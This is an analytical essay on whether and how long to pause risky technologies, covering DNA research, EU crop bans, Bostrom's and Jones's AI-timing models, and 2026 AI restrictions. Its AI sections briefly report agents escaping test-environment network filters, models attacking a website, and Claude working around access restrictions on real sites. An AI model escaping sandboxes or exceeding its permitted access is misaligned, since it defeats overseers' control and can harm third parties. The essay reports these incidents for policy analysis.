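The hurdle also assumes that the EU would approve the beet if the news were good. If the EU would refuse the crop whatever it learned, it has no option to protect. The analyst should then drop the hurdle and compare the benefits with the expected irreversible harm. Without the hurdle, a permanent refusal is harder to justify than a temporary one.

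Six years of waiting cost about €1 billion by the study's figures. This is an upper limit, because farmers would have taken several years to adopt the new seed. The EU has still not approved the beet for cultivation, so the losses continued after 2004, although a 2006 sugar market reform reduced the area of beet and therefore the yearly loss. American farmers switched almost completely to the new seed within about three years of its commercial launch, which suggests the savings were real.

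### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. The government was concerned that people could get round the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

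The public saw very little of the evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had supplied their evidence only verbally. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had published neither the order nor its legal basis, which was most likely a 2018 law on goods with both civilian and military uses. The government also published no test for ending the order. The closest it came was a remark by David Sacks, a White House adviser, who wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem, after which the control could be lifted (InfoQ, 2026).

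The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June, the government withdrew the controls altogether, and customers had both models back the next day.

Anthropic says it tested other models during those 18 days and found that several weaker ones, including competitors' products, could do what had alarmed the government. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre judged both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. If so, the alarm was largely false. But Anthropic wanted the order lifted, and the government has not published its own account.

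Some restrictions remained after the order was lifted. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In return for the lifting of the order, Anthropic promised, among other things, to look for security risks and report malicious activity to the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commerce Department may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its promises or if circumstances change. Bove wrote that the models' return restored the status quo, which is true of who could use them but leaves out these conditions.

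Other harms are harder to measure. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the AI critic Gary Marcus's prediction that the order would drive Chinese-born researchers home and frighten investors. An 18-day interruption could do this kind of damage even if customers quickly forgot it, because it shows that access could be cut off again.

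Rival companies mostly continued as before. The order did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, but OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its own work twice that summer and autumn. The first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face and early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

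The two-week figure is incomplete. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, and a significant number of other jobs remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI reported great cost and delay to its research. It also expected its new monitoring to use about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, an overhead that continues after the pause.

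The second pause followed another escape, on 20 September. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese business daily 北京商报, an AI agent found a gap in the network filters around its test environment and contacted a public chatbot. The company's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer received it three minutes later. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had halted training and evaluation of its newest models and all internal use of them with tools. ChatGPT and its other public services kept running.

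OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The company both set this condition and judged whether it had been met. OpenAI's account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives 1 October as the end of the pause, six days after the company announced the pause. On 23 October, three weeks after the pause ended, Reuters reported the company's statement that it had resumed training, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In the meantime, an outsider could not have told whether the pause was still in force.

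Training resumed without internet access. OpenAI also abandoned the run in which the agent had escaped and planned to start a new one with more safeguards, so the computing power already used on that run could not be recovered. These alarms were real and provided useful evidence. OpenAI found and repaired specific faults in days or weeks because it controlled the systems involved.

### Anthropic's limits on its own tests

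Anthropic also restricted itself several times in 2026. After its models took unauthorized actions during security tests, it stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and later resumed them with new controls, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. It also paused some training and moved staff to security work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Such criteria are easier to check than a company's confidence, though Anthropic again did the checking.

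On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further incidents in which Claude had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access code. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

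Customers lose nothing directly from this suspension, but it limits what Anthropic can learn, because Anthropic cannot observe how a model would behave on the internet if the model has no access to it during a test. Anthropic can build imitation websites, but more realistic ones cost more, and a capable model may notice the difference. The suspension is too recent to count as an example of a restriction that ended or persisted.

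### Why some halts outlast their reasons

The cases differ in most of the features that might explain how long they lasted.

| Restriction | Length | Who could lift it | End date or test | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months, then guidelines | The scientists, later the NIH | Better assessment or containment of the hazard | Joined in |
| Gain-of-function funding | 38 months | US government | Adoption of a new policy | Free to continue with other money |
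| European modified crops | 5½ years, with little cultivation since | The Commission and national governments | Labelling and tracing rules | Continued outside the EU |
| June export-control order | 18 days | Commerce Department | None published | Continued, though OpenAI limited one release |
| OpenAI, first pause | 2 weeks, longer for some work | OpenAI | Its own security requirements | No general halt |
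| OpenAI, second pause | 6 days from its announcement | OpenAI | Its own confidence in new safeguards | No general halt |
| Anthropic, internet access in tests | Since October 2026 | Anthropic | Too recent to judge | Free to continue |

None of the halts ended on a date fixed in advance. The 2012 influenza pause was supposed to last 60 days and lasted about a year. Having a test did not guarantee a quick end either, because evidence ends a restriction only if the people who can lift it were waiting for that evidence. The EU met the clear test set for its restriction on modified crops, but the governments that disliked the crops turned out to have other objections. Neither labelling rules nor a field trial could settle whether people wanted the crops in their countryside.

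The default outcome when nobody decides matters more than the wording of the test. A crop in Europe needs approval before anyone can plant it, so a deadlock between governments keeps it out of the fields. The American funding pause worked similarly, continuing until officials finished writing a policy. If a restriction expires unless someone renews it, a deadlock ends it instead. A false alarm then does less harm, but a deadlock could also end a restriction that people still need.

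The losses from delay also fell on different people in each case. OpenAI bore the losses from its own pauses and could end them, so it had a strong incentive to end them quickly, perhaps too quickly. The Commerce Department lost nothing from the June order, but it faced one large company that was losing business every day and said so publicly. European officials lost nothing by holding up a crop. The farmers who would have gained from it were scattered, and most had never grown it.

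Competition also pushes companies to end a pause. In August, after OpenAI had paused, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September Anthropic had disclosed a partial pause, but neither company stopped altogether. A firm that pauses alone falls further behind its competitors each week, so it is unlikely to keep an unnecessary pause but also likely to end a necessary one early. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that slowdowns should be predictable and verifiable across the leading companies rather than ad hoc.

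Restrictions are seldom either lifted entirely or kept in full. The moratorium on recombinant DNA became a set of guidelines, the funding pause became a review procedure, and the June order left behind a stricter filter and a list of promises. The decision rule uses one probability that a restriction stays in force and one cost if it does. A more realistic version would allow for a high chance that some of the restriction stays in force at a small part of the original cost. In the invented example, the restriction's lasting cost was 50. If an unnecessary halt always left behind rules that cost a tenth of that, the expected cost would be 0.95 × 5, or about 5, which is half the expected cost of a 20 percent chance that the whole restriction persisted.

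### How much a few cases can prove

The decision rule depends on the probability that a restriction persists after a false alarm, and most of these cases do not help estimate it. OpenAI's alarms were real, and scientists still disagree about gain-of-function research. The alarms over recombinant DNA, the safety of eating modified crops, and Fable 5 look largely false in hindsight. The halts on recombinant DNA and Fable 5 ended fairly soon, but Europe's halt on growing modified crops largely persisted.

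Suppose someone starts by treating every chance of persistence from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After one persistent case in three, her average estimate is (1 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 40 percent, and she should be 90 percent sure that the true chance is between about 10 and 75 percent. If she instead counts the European halt as lifted in 2004, because imports resumed, the average falls to 20 percent and the range becomes 1 to 53 percent. In the invented example, the choice between restricting and waiting depended on whether the chance was above or below about 10 percent, so three cases are too few to settle that choice.

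Even these wide ranges are too narrow, because the calculation treats the cases as repeated draws from the same process. A request by eleven scientists that their colleagues wait has little in common with a government order to one company or a dispute among EU member states. The choice of cases is also biased, because people forget short pauses that caused no trouble and seldom describe a ban as temporary once it has lasted for decades.

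The AI cases are also very recent, so their outcomes may not be clear yet. By the summer of 2004, Europe had new rules in force and a new approval, and an observer could reasonably have recorded the halt as over. It took another decade to become clear how little European farmers would be allowed to plant.

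## What delay costs when lives are at stake

A restriction does harm while it lasts, even if the people in charge lift it on time. In the decision rule, this harm is c, the benefits that people go without until the evidence arrives. If advanced AI would cure diseases, c includes the lives of everyone who dies of those diseases in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI could prevent even a tenth of these deaths, a year's delay would result in about six million more deaths.

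The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people should wait for safer AI if some of them will die during the wait. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and he has warned about its dangers for many years. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live later, for future work.

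### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Bostrom estimates that people alive today have about 40 years left on average. He subtracts the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of 73 and rounds the result. He supposes that a failed superintelligence would kill everyone at once, while a successful one would hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live for about 1/0.0007, or 1,400, years on average.

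If the probability of failure is x, launching now gives each person (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, and never launching gives 40. Launching therefore gives more years if

x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that it would be "highly misleading" to call a 97 percent risk acceptable. The figure is only the point at which the two life expectancies are equal. It does not account for how the extra years are distributed, and it gives a person's thousandth year the same weight as her next one. It also leaves out the option of launching later, much as the analyst in the valley example left out the option of building the dam later.

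### How long to wait for safer AI

Bostrom next lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent), m₁ the rate after a successful launch, p₀ the risk of catastrophe today and r the rate at which research lowers it. The wait that gives people the most years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

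Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls by a tenth of its remaining value each year, so r is about 0.105. The best wait is then 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19 percent. Waiting another year would lower it by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so the loss would also be about 2 points.

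He then adds three refinements. Discounting future years at 3 percent makes distant centuries count for less, which favours waiting. If life after the launch would be twice as good, people should wait less. Diminishing returns also favour waiting, because an extra decade is worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. The table gives some of his results, with each row adding to the one above.

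| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20%, falls 10% a year | Starts at 50%, falls 1% a year | Starts at 50%, falls 10% a year | Starts at 50%, falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life twice as good afterwards | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
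| Diminishing returns to long life | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Very slow safety progress can favour an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress can favour one because the work is soon done. The best plan can still be extremely dangerous. With all three refinements, a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the optimal launch in the model carries a 21 percent risk of killing everyone.

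The model also overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. The 62 million deaths a year are less than 1 percent of the world's population, but the model's annual death rate is 2.5 percent because it uses the same rate at every age instead of one that rises with age. At a death rate of 1 percent, the formula gives a wait of about 17 years instead of 9.4.

The best time to launch also differs from person to person. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the formula gives a wait of four months for someone with ten years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with sixty. As Bostrom points out, people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch, so a government that gives priority to the worst off should wait less.

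### Pausing when learning is fastest

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slow down after they have solved the easier problems. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. For about four months after the system is ready, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent. The rate is 25 percent for the next year, then 5 percent, and eventually 2 percent.

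If the risk is 50 percent today, the best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years, just long enough to cover the two fast stages. A month's delay at the start of the pause removes almost 10 percent of the remaining risk, compared with less than half a percent for a month's delay before the system exists. A planner who could also speed up development would skip the first five years and then pause for the same 1.3 years. She would launch five years sooner, at an extinction risk of about 26 percent instead of 20. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

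Most of the gain from this pause comes from the system getting safer, not from quasi-option value. The risk falls on a known schedule, so the planner learns nothing that could change her mind. Bostrom then adds safety tests that she can learn from. The planner now starts without knowing the risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, and after each result she decides whether to launch or keep working.

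These tests can shorten or lengthen the wait. In one scenario they bring the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2. In another they delay it from 1.5 years to 3.0 and lower the average risk at launch from 15 percent to under 12. The gain in expected welfare is always below 4 percent, partly because the tests are few and weak. A system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times in ten, and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight times in ten, so a pass barely distinguishes them.

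The advice to hurry and then pause assumes that a finished system does no harm until its developer deploys it. But the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. Thieves could also steal a finished model's weights during the pause, so reaching the capability is hard to reverse. Bostrom puts the leading developer's head start at a few months, so competitors would overtake it if it paused alone for 1.3 years. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire.

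### Future people, the size of the benefit and consent

Even a modest concern for future generations makes the best delay much longer. A reader in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the simplest timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch would then be about 6 percent instead of 19, but about a quarter of the people alive today would die before the launch, if the model's death rate is right.

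Bostrom replied to such criticism that he endorses the person-affecting view only as one part of a more plausible ethics. He added that governments act more as if they cared about their living citizens than about all possible future people. Oliver Habryka, one of the critics, answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. This seems right, and the 11-year result shows that even a little concern can justify a long delay.

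Jan Kulveit objected that even people alive today want things the model leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk. That concedes much of the objection, because people alive today have that wish.

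The size of the benefit is also an assumption. Bostrom said in the same discussion that he chose 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy could rise even at a high risk. If the treatment raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the break-even risk would be 33 percent. Another reader asked why everyone would get the treatment. If one person in ten got it and the rest still had 40 years, the break-even risk would be 77 percent. If one in a hundred got it, the break-even risk would be 25 percent.

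Ordinary medicine, or AI built only for medical research, might lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait. In a scenario where the system is already available and the risk is 50 percent, the best pause is 6.3 years instead of 1.3 if the death rate has fallen to 1 in 1,400 a year. Critics complained that he never estimates how likely such medical progress is.

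Nobody has measured the rates of safety progress either. For rates between 1 and 50 percent a year, the best wait in the table ranges from nothing to 29 years with the same starting risk. The 70 percent burst is a guess about research on a system that does not exist yet, and the advice to hurry depends heavily on that guess.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, but concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. Kulveit had raised a similar worry in the online discussion, where Bostrom said that a surgical patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks. On his account, the calculation can inform a choice without settling who should make it.

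People who would die during a delay have not consented to it either. One of Bostrom's supporters argued that a government that blocks a cure harms the patients who die without it, while an opponent called the missing cure a forgone benefit. Those deaths count the same in an expected-value calculation under either description. The disagreement matters for consent, because most people think a surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate, but that a researcher can retire without asking the patients who might have benefited from the work.

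### Growth against extinction

Delay also costs people income. If AI raised growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, each year of delay would leave incomes about 7 percent lower at every later date. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction such growth could justify.

In his first model, each year that people run AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. He admits he made up the 1 percent. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times a person's yearly consumption. Running AI for another year therefore gains 10 percent of consumption and loses 1 percent of six times consumption, or 6 percent. People should keep running it until a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year.

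How soon that happens depends on people's relative risk aversion, which is how fast extra money loses value to them. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's.

- If relative risk aversion is 1, a year of life is worth 6 + ln c times consumption. This reaches 10 when c is 55, after 40 years of growth and a 33 percent chance of extinction.
- If it is 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 times consumption. This reaches 10 when c is 1.57, after 4.5 years and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

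If the risk were 2 percent a year, people should not run AI at all in either case, because they would lose 12 percent to gain 10.

Jones then considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or brings lasting benefits. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
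| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When relative risk aversion is above 1, the satisfaction people get from consumption has a limit, so even unlimited wealth adds little to an already comfortable life. Longer lives are not subject to that limit. In Jones's model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and makes a risk of more than one in four worth taking. The case for accepting a large risk therefore rests mainly on medicine, as it does in Bostrom's model. A delay that slowed only economic growth would be much easier to justify.

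Giving the future more weight does not always favour caution in this model. With a lower discount rate, unlimited consumption and relative risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable risk falls to about 3 percent if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. It rises to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate, because future generations would live longer too. But the model again compares going ahead with AI now to never doing so. If people could get the same cures ten years later at a lower risk, someone who cared about all future generations would lose very little by waiting.

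Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until nobody can lower the risk any further. He notes that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, whereas many people think the chance of extinction is worse. Tom Houlden extended the model to include pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024). In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, some pause is best under some assumptions.

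### Paying for faster safety research

Society can also reduce the risk, and possibly shorten the delay, by spending more on safety research. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, with a starting risk of 50 percent, raising the rate of safety progress from 10 to 50 percent a year shortens the best wait from 9.4 years to 3.9 and lowers the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 3 percent.

Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than average annual income. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending 5 percent of national income a year. He also points out that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its income during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

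These comparisons leave out whether the money would work. In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Jones's slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025) use deliberately low figures to estimate the best share of income to spend on reducing the risk. They assume that the risk is 1 percent, that a 1 percent rise in spending reduces it by 0.01 percent, and that a life is worth 180 times yearly consumption. These figures give a best share of 1.8 percent. The slides describe $100 billion a year, about a third of 1 percent of American income, as easy to justify. But the figure for how much spending reduces the risk is a guess, and if it were ten times lower, the best share would be under 0.2 percent.

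Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, so the case for this spending does not depend on counting future generations. They add that democratic governments cannot base policy on an argument that counts all future generations, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

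### Would the argument have delayed the industrial revolution?

Some supporters of an AI pause make a very broad version of the option argument. They say that because AI will change the world irreversibly and people are still learning about it, people should wait. Critics reply that every action is irreversible to some extent. In their view, the argument amounts to a rule against large changes, which would have delayed the industrial revolution and much social progress.

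At a growth rate of 2 percent, delaying the industrial revolution by ten years would have left incomes 18 percent lower at every later date. The option argument requires useful evidence to arrive during the delay, and little would have, since people could hardly have studied the effects of factories without building any. The revolution's good outcome does not by itself prove that caution would have been wrong, because nobody could have known it in advance.

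The degree of irreversibility also differs. Industry spread one factory and one country at a time, so people could see its effects elsewhere and pass laws on working conditions afterwards. No single early factory committed the whole world to an outcome. Some effects were still permanent, including part of the carbon dioxide from burning coal, but nobody in 1780 knew to look for that danger.

In the online discussion, Habryka made a similar objection to Bostrom's reasoning. He argued that if earlier generations had considered only their own lifespans, they would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

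Each objection applies more to some decisions about AI than to others. A school that adopts an AI tutor can drop it next term and may learn little about it by waiting. But publishing the weights of a dangerous model is irreversible, and the developer can learn a good deal by testing the model first.

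## Regulate now, wait, or build capacity first

People who accept the option argument disagree about which option a government should protect. Some want to keep the freedom to write AI laws later, and others the freedom to do without a dangerous system. Between them they have proposed four policies: passing no new laws yet, building the ability to regulate, restricting development, and passing laws that are easy to change.

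### Waiting

Rinehart argues that by waiting, legislators keep the option to write a better law once they see where problems arise. He says AI is already subject to regulation in the meantime, citing more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents, as well as agencies' powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

His argument works only if a law is harder to repeal than to pass, a premise he does not defend. Winter and Bullock give some support for it. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so they think it would be unlikely to reverse a broad ban on state AI laws. The same reasoning applies to other federal statutes. But it also weakens the case for waiting, because the option to legislate later is worth less if Congress will struggle to pass a good law after bad news.

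Rinehart also considers the harm from a needless law that is hard to repeal, but not the lasting harm that delay could do. Suppose a needless law would do 50 units of harm before Congress repealed it, and delay would do D units of lasting harm if the danger is real. Under the rough rule for comparing irreversible mistakes, Congress should act now if the probability of danger is above 50/(50 + D). That threshold is 83 percent if D is 10, but only 10 percent if D is 450. So even if laws are hard to repeal, we can't decide whether Congress should wait without an estimate of D.

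Rinehart replies to critics who fear catastrophe that "detection is more important than prevention". This holds only if someone is monitoring for problems and detection leaves enough time to act. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they demand too much evidence before regulating. They compare such demands to the tobacco industry's calls for more evidence in the 1960s, which served to delay regulation. They propose that the first AI rules be ones that produce evidence. Someone who favours waiting has good reason to accept such rules, since waiting is useful only if evidence arrives.

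### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock assume that AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. They also assume that AI's military uses will make some government oversight inevitable, and that governments need years to prepare for it.

- **Reporting.** Companies would send sensitive information about their models to a government agency and publish the rest. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months.
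- **Whistleblower protection.** California's 2025 AI law, SB 53, gives special protection only to employees who work on catastrophic risks. A bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law.
- **Evaluations.** Congress would give the government's AI testing centre a permanent legal basis and more money, and governments would support independent testers.
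- **Security.** Government standards would help companies protect model weights from theft. Companies that wanted federal contracts might have to meet them.
- **Hiring.** Agencies would pay more and keep a reserve of private experts to call on in an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart.
- **Definitions that agencies can update.** SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Changing the limit in the bill would have required another bill.

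Winter and Bullock expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but barely slow innovation. So small an effect on innovation is plausible for reports that companies largely write already, but less certain for audits, which Winter and Bullock admit are more burdensome.

They also want governments to spend an "almost unlimited" amount on preparation, because even a 5 percent chance of some benefit would repay the money. This doesn't follow, since the size of the benefit matters too. If a good transition to advanced AI is worth $100 trillion, and a programme has a 5 percent chance of improving it by a thousandth of one percent, the programme is worth $50 million.

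The most serious gap in the proposal is that it does not say when a government should use its new powers. A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the essay, pointed this out. Bullock concedes that people may never agree on when regulation has become urgent. The full essay suggests that stronger rules may be necessary once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. That would be too late for a harm that becomes permanent early. Winter and Bullock mention rules that take effect when a stated condition occurs, which could fill the gap, but they do not specify the conditions.

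Another objection is that a government with more power to regulate will find more reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should oversee the agencies, and that most of the measures they propose gather information rather than let officials give orders. They deliberately left out wider emergency powers. In their view, the US government's dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026 showed how officials could turn such powers against a company over a contract negotiation.

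Keeping a government unprepared does not protect companies either. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, predicts that alarmed politicians with no sophisticated measure ready will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a laboratory or two. The June 2026 export-control order was already blunt, cutting off two models for everyone.

Building capacity may also take too long. In the earlier example of a harm that takes 14 years on average to become permanent, there is a 19 percent chance that it would do so during three years of preparation. Winter and Bullock reply that this risk is a reason to begin at once, and that even a rushed response will go better if the government already has experts and information. But neither answer helps with a danger that needs a restriction before the government has that capacity.

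They add that people who want stricter rules should support theirs anyway, because a treaty banning advanced AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They wrote this in April 2026, and the political situation has changed since. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and that their leaders have called for an AI bill, though the White House may resist it.

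### Conditional pauses

Under a conditional pause, developers or governments decide in advance which test results will stop development and what evidence will allow it to resume. Supporters argue that pausing later gives researchers more capable models to study and lets people keep learning from ordinary use in the meantime. A conditional pause is also easier to agree on, because nobody has to give anything up until the danger appears.

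Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, similarly thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He thinks they can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete pause but proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators working inside each company. The law would also limit how far AI systems can speed up the development of their successors.

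This limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The government could also block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei runs Anthropic, which such a law would cover and which has voluntarily begun a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) opposes relying on a system in which a company must halt only if outside auditors reject its argument that a model is safe. He says nobody yet knows how to make this argument convincingly for a model capable of serious harm, so auditors would have to rely on personal judgment while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Such a system would also not cover dangers that arise without deployment, such as the theft of a company's methods.

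Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and a halt takes six months to arrange, the ability will grow to 2.8 times its level at the trigger before development stops. The government must therefore set the trigger at about 35 percent of the dangerous level.

### Immediate pauses

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) claim that the US government could slow AI development now with little preparation. They write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours much slower development. As a stopgap, they suggest a temporary ban on improving the most capable models, enforced by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.

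Later rules could be less strict. A company might have to devote 70 percent of its computing power to customers and 25 percent to safety work that it publishes, or use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The group would ultimately prefer to limit the risk each company may impose, but this would need more preparation. Its example limit, a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month, would allow a risk of about 11 percent over a year.

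The length of a restriction can differ greatly from the delay it causes. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives modelled estimates for several measures, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a cap on computing power.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one large training run, while other research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
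| 14-day waiting period for each new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period for each new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| Capabilities research limited to 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 | Very rapid AI self-improvement | 1 year |

These estimates are very uncertain, and all come from the same group. Even so, they show why a government should ask how much time a restriction gains as well as how long it lasts. A company that postpones a training run can use the interval to improve its methods.

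If Amodei is right that a year or two is enough, a limit like the one in the last row might provide most of that time. Lifland thinks that many years are needed and that the American lead over China is far too short to provide them. They disagree mainly about how hard the safety research will be, which nobody can measure yet.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to accept another when it would help. A badly designed one may produce paperwork that crowds out real safety work. Developers may move to countries with weaker rules, and an exemption for national security would shift work to the military, where the public sees less of it. If chips and methods keep improving during the pause, AI may advance suddenly afterward. Enforcement may require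 intrusive surveillance, and a temporary pause may become permanent. The campaign itself could intensify competition between countries, or discredit people who warned of a danger that did not appear.

Advocates reply that many of these describe a failed pause, since a successful one would also cover chips, algorithms and military projects. But any pause policy a government chooses may fail, so the calculation should include the harm from a partial pause.

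Some of the pause advocates' other replies are more convincing. During a pause, people could keep using existing AI systems and adapting to them. Governments also control nuclear materials without imposing worldwide surveillance, although AI chips are much more common. Advocates add that a first pause would create the means to impose a second, but that depends on how people remember the first. Covid-19 lockdowns gave governments experience but may have made the public less willing to accept new ones.

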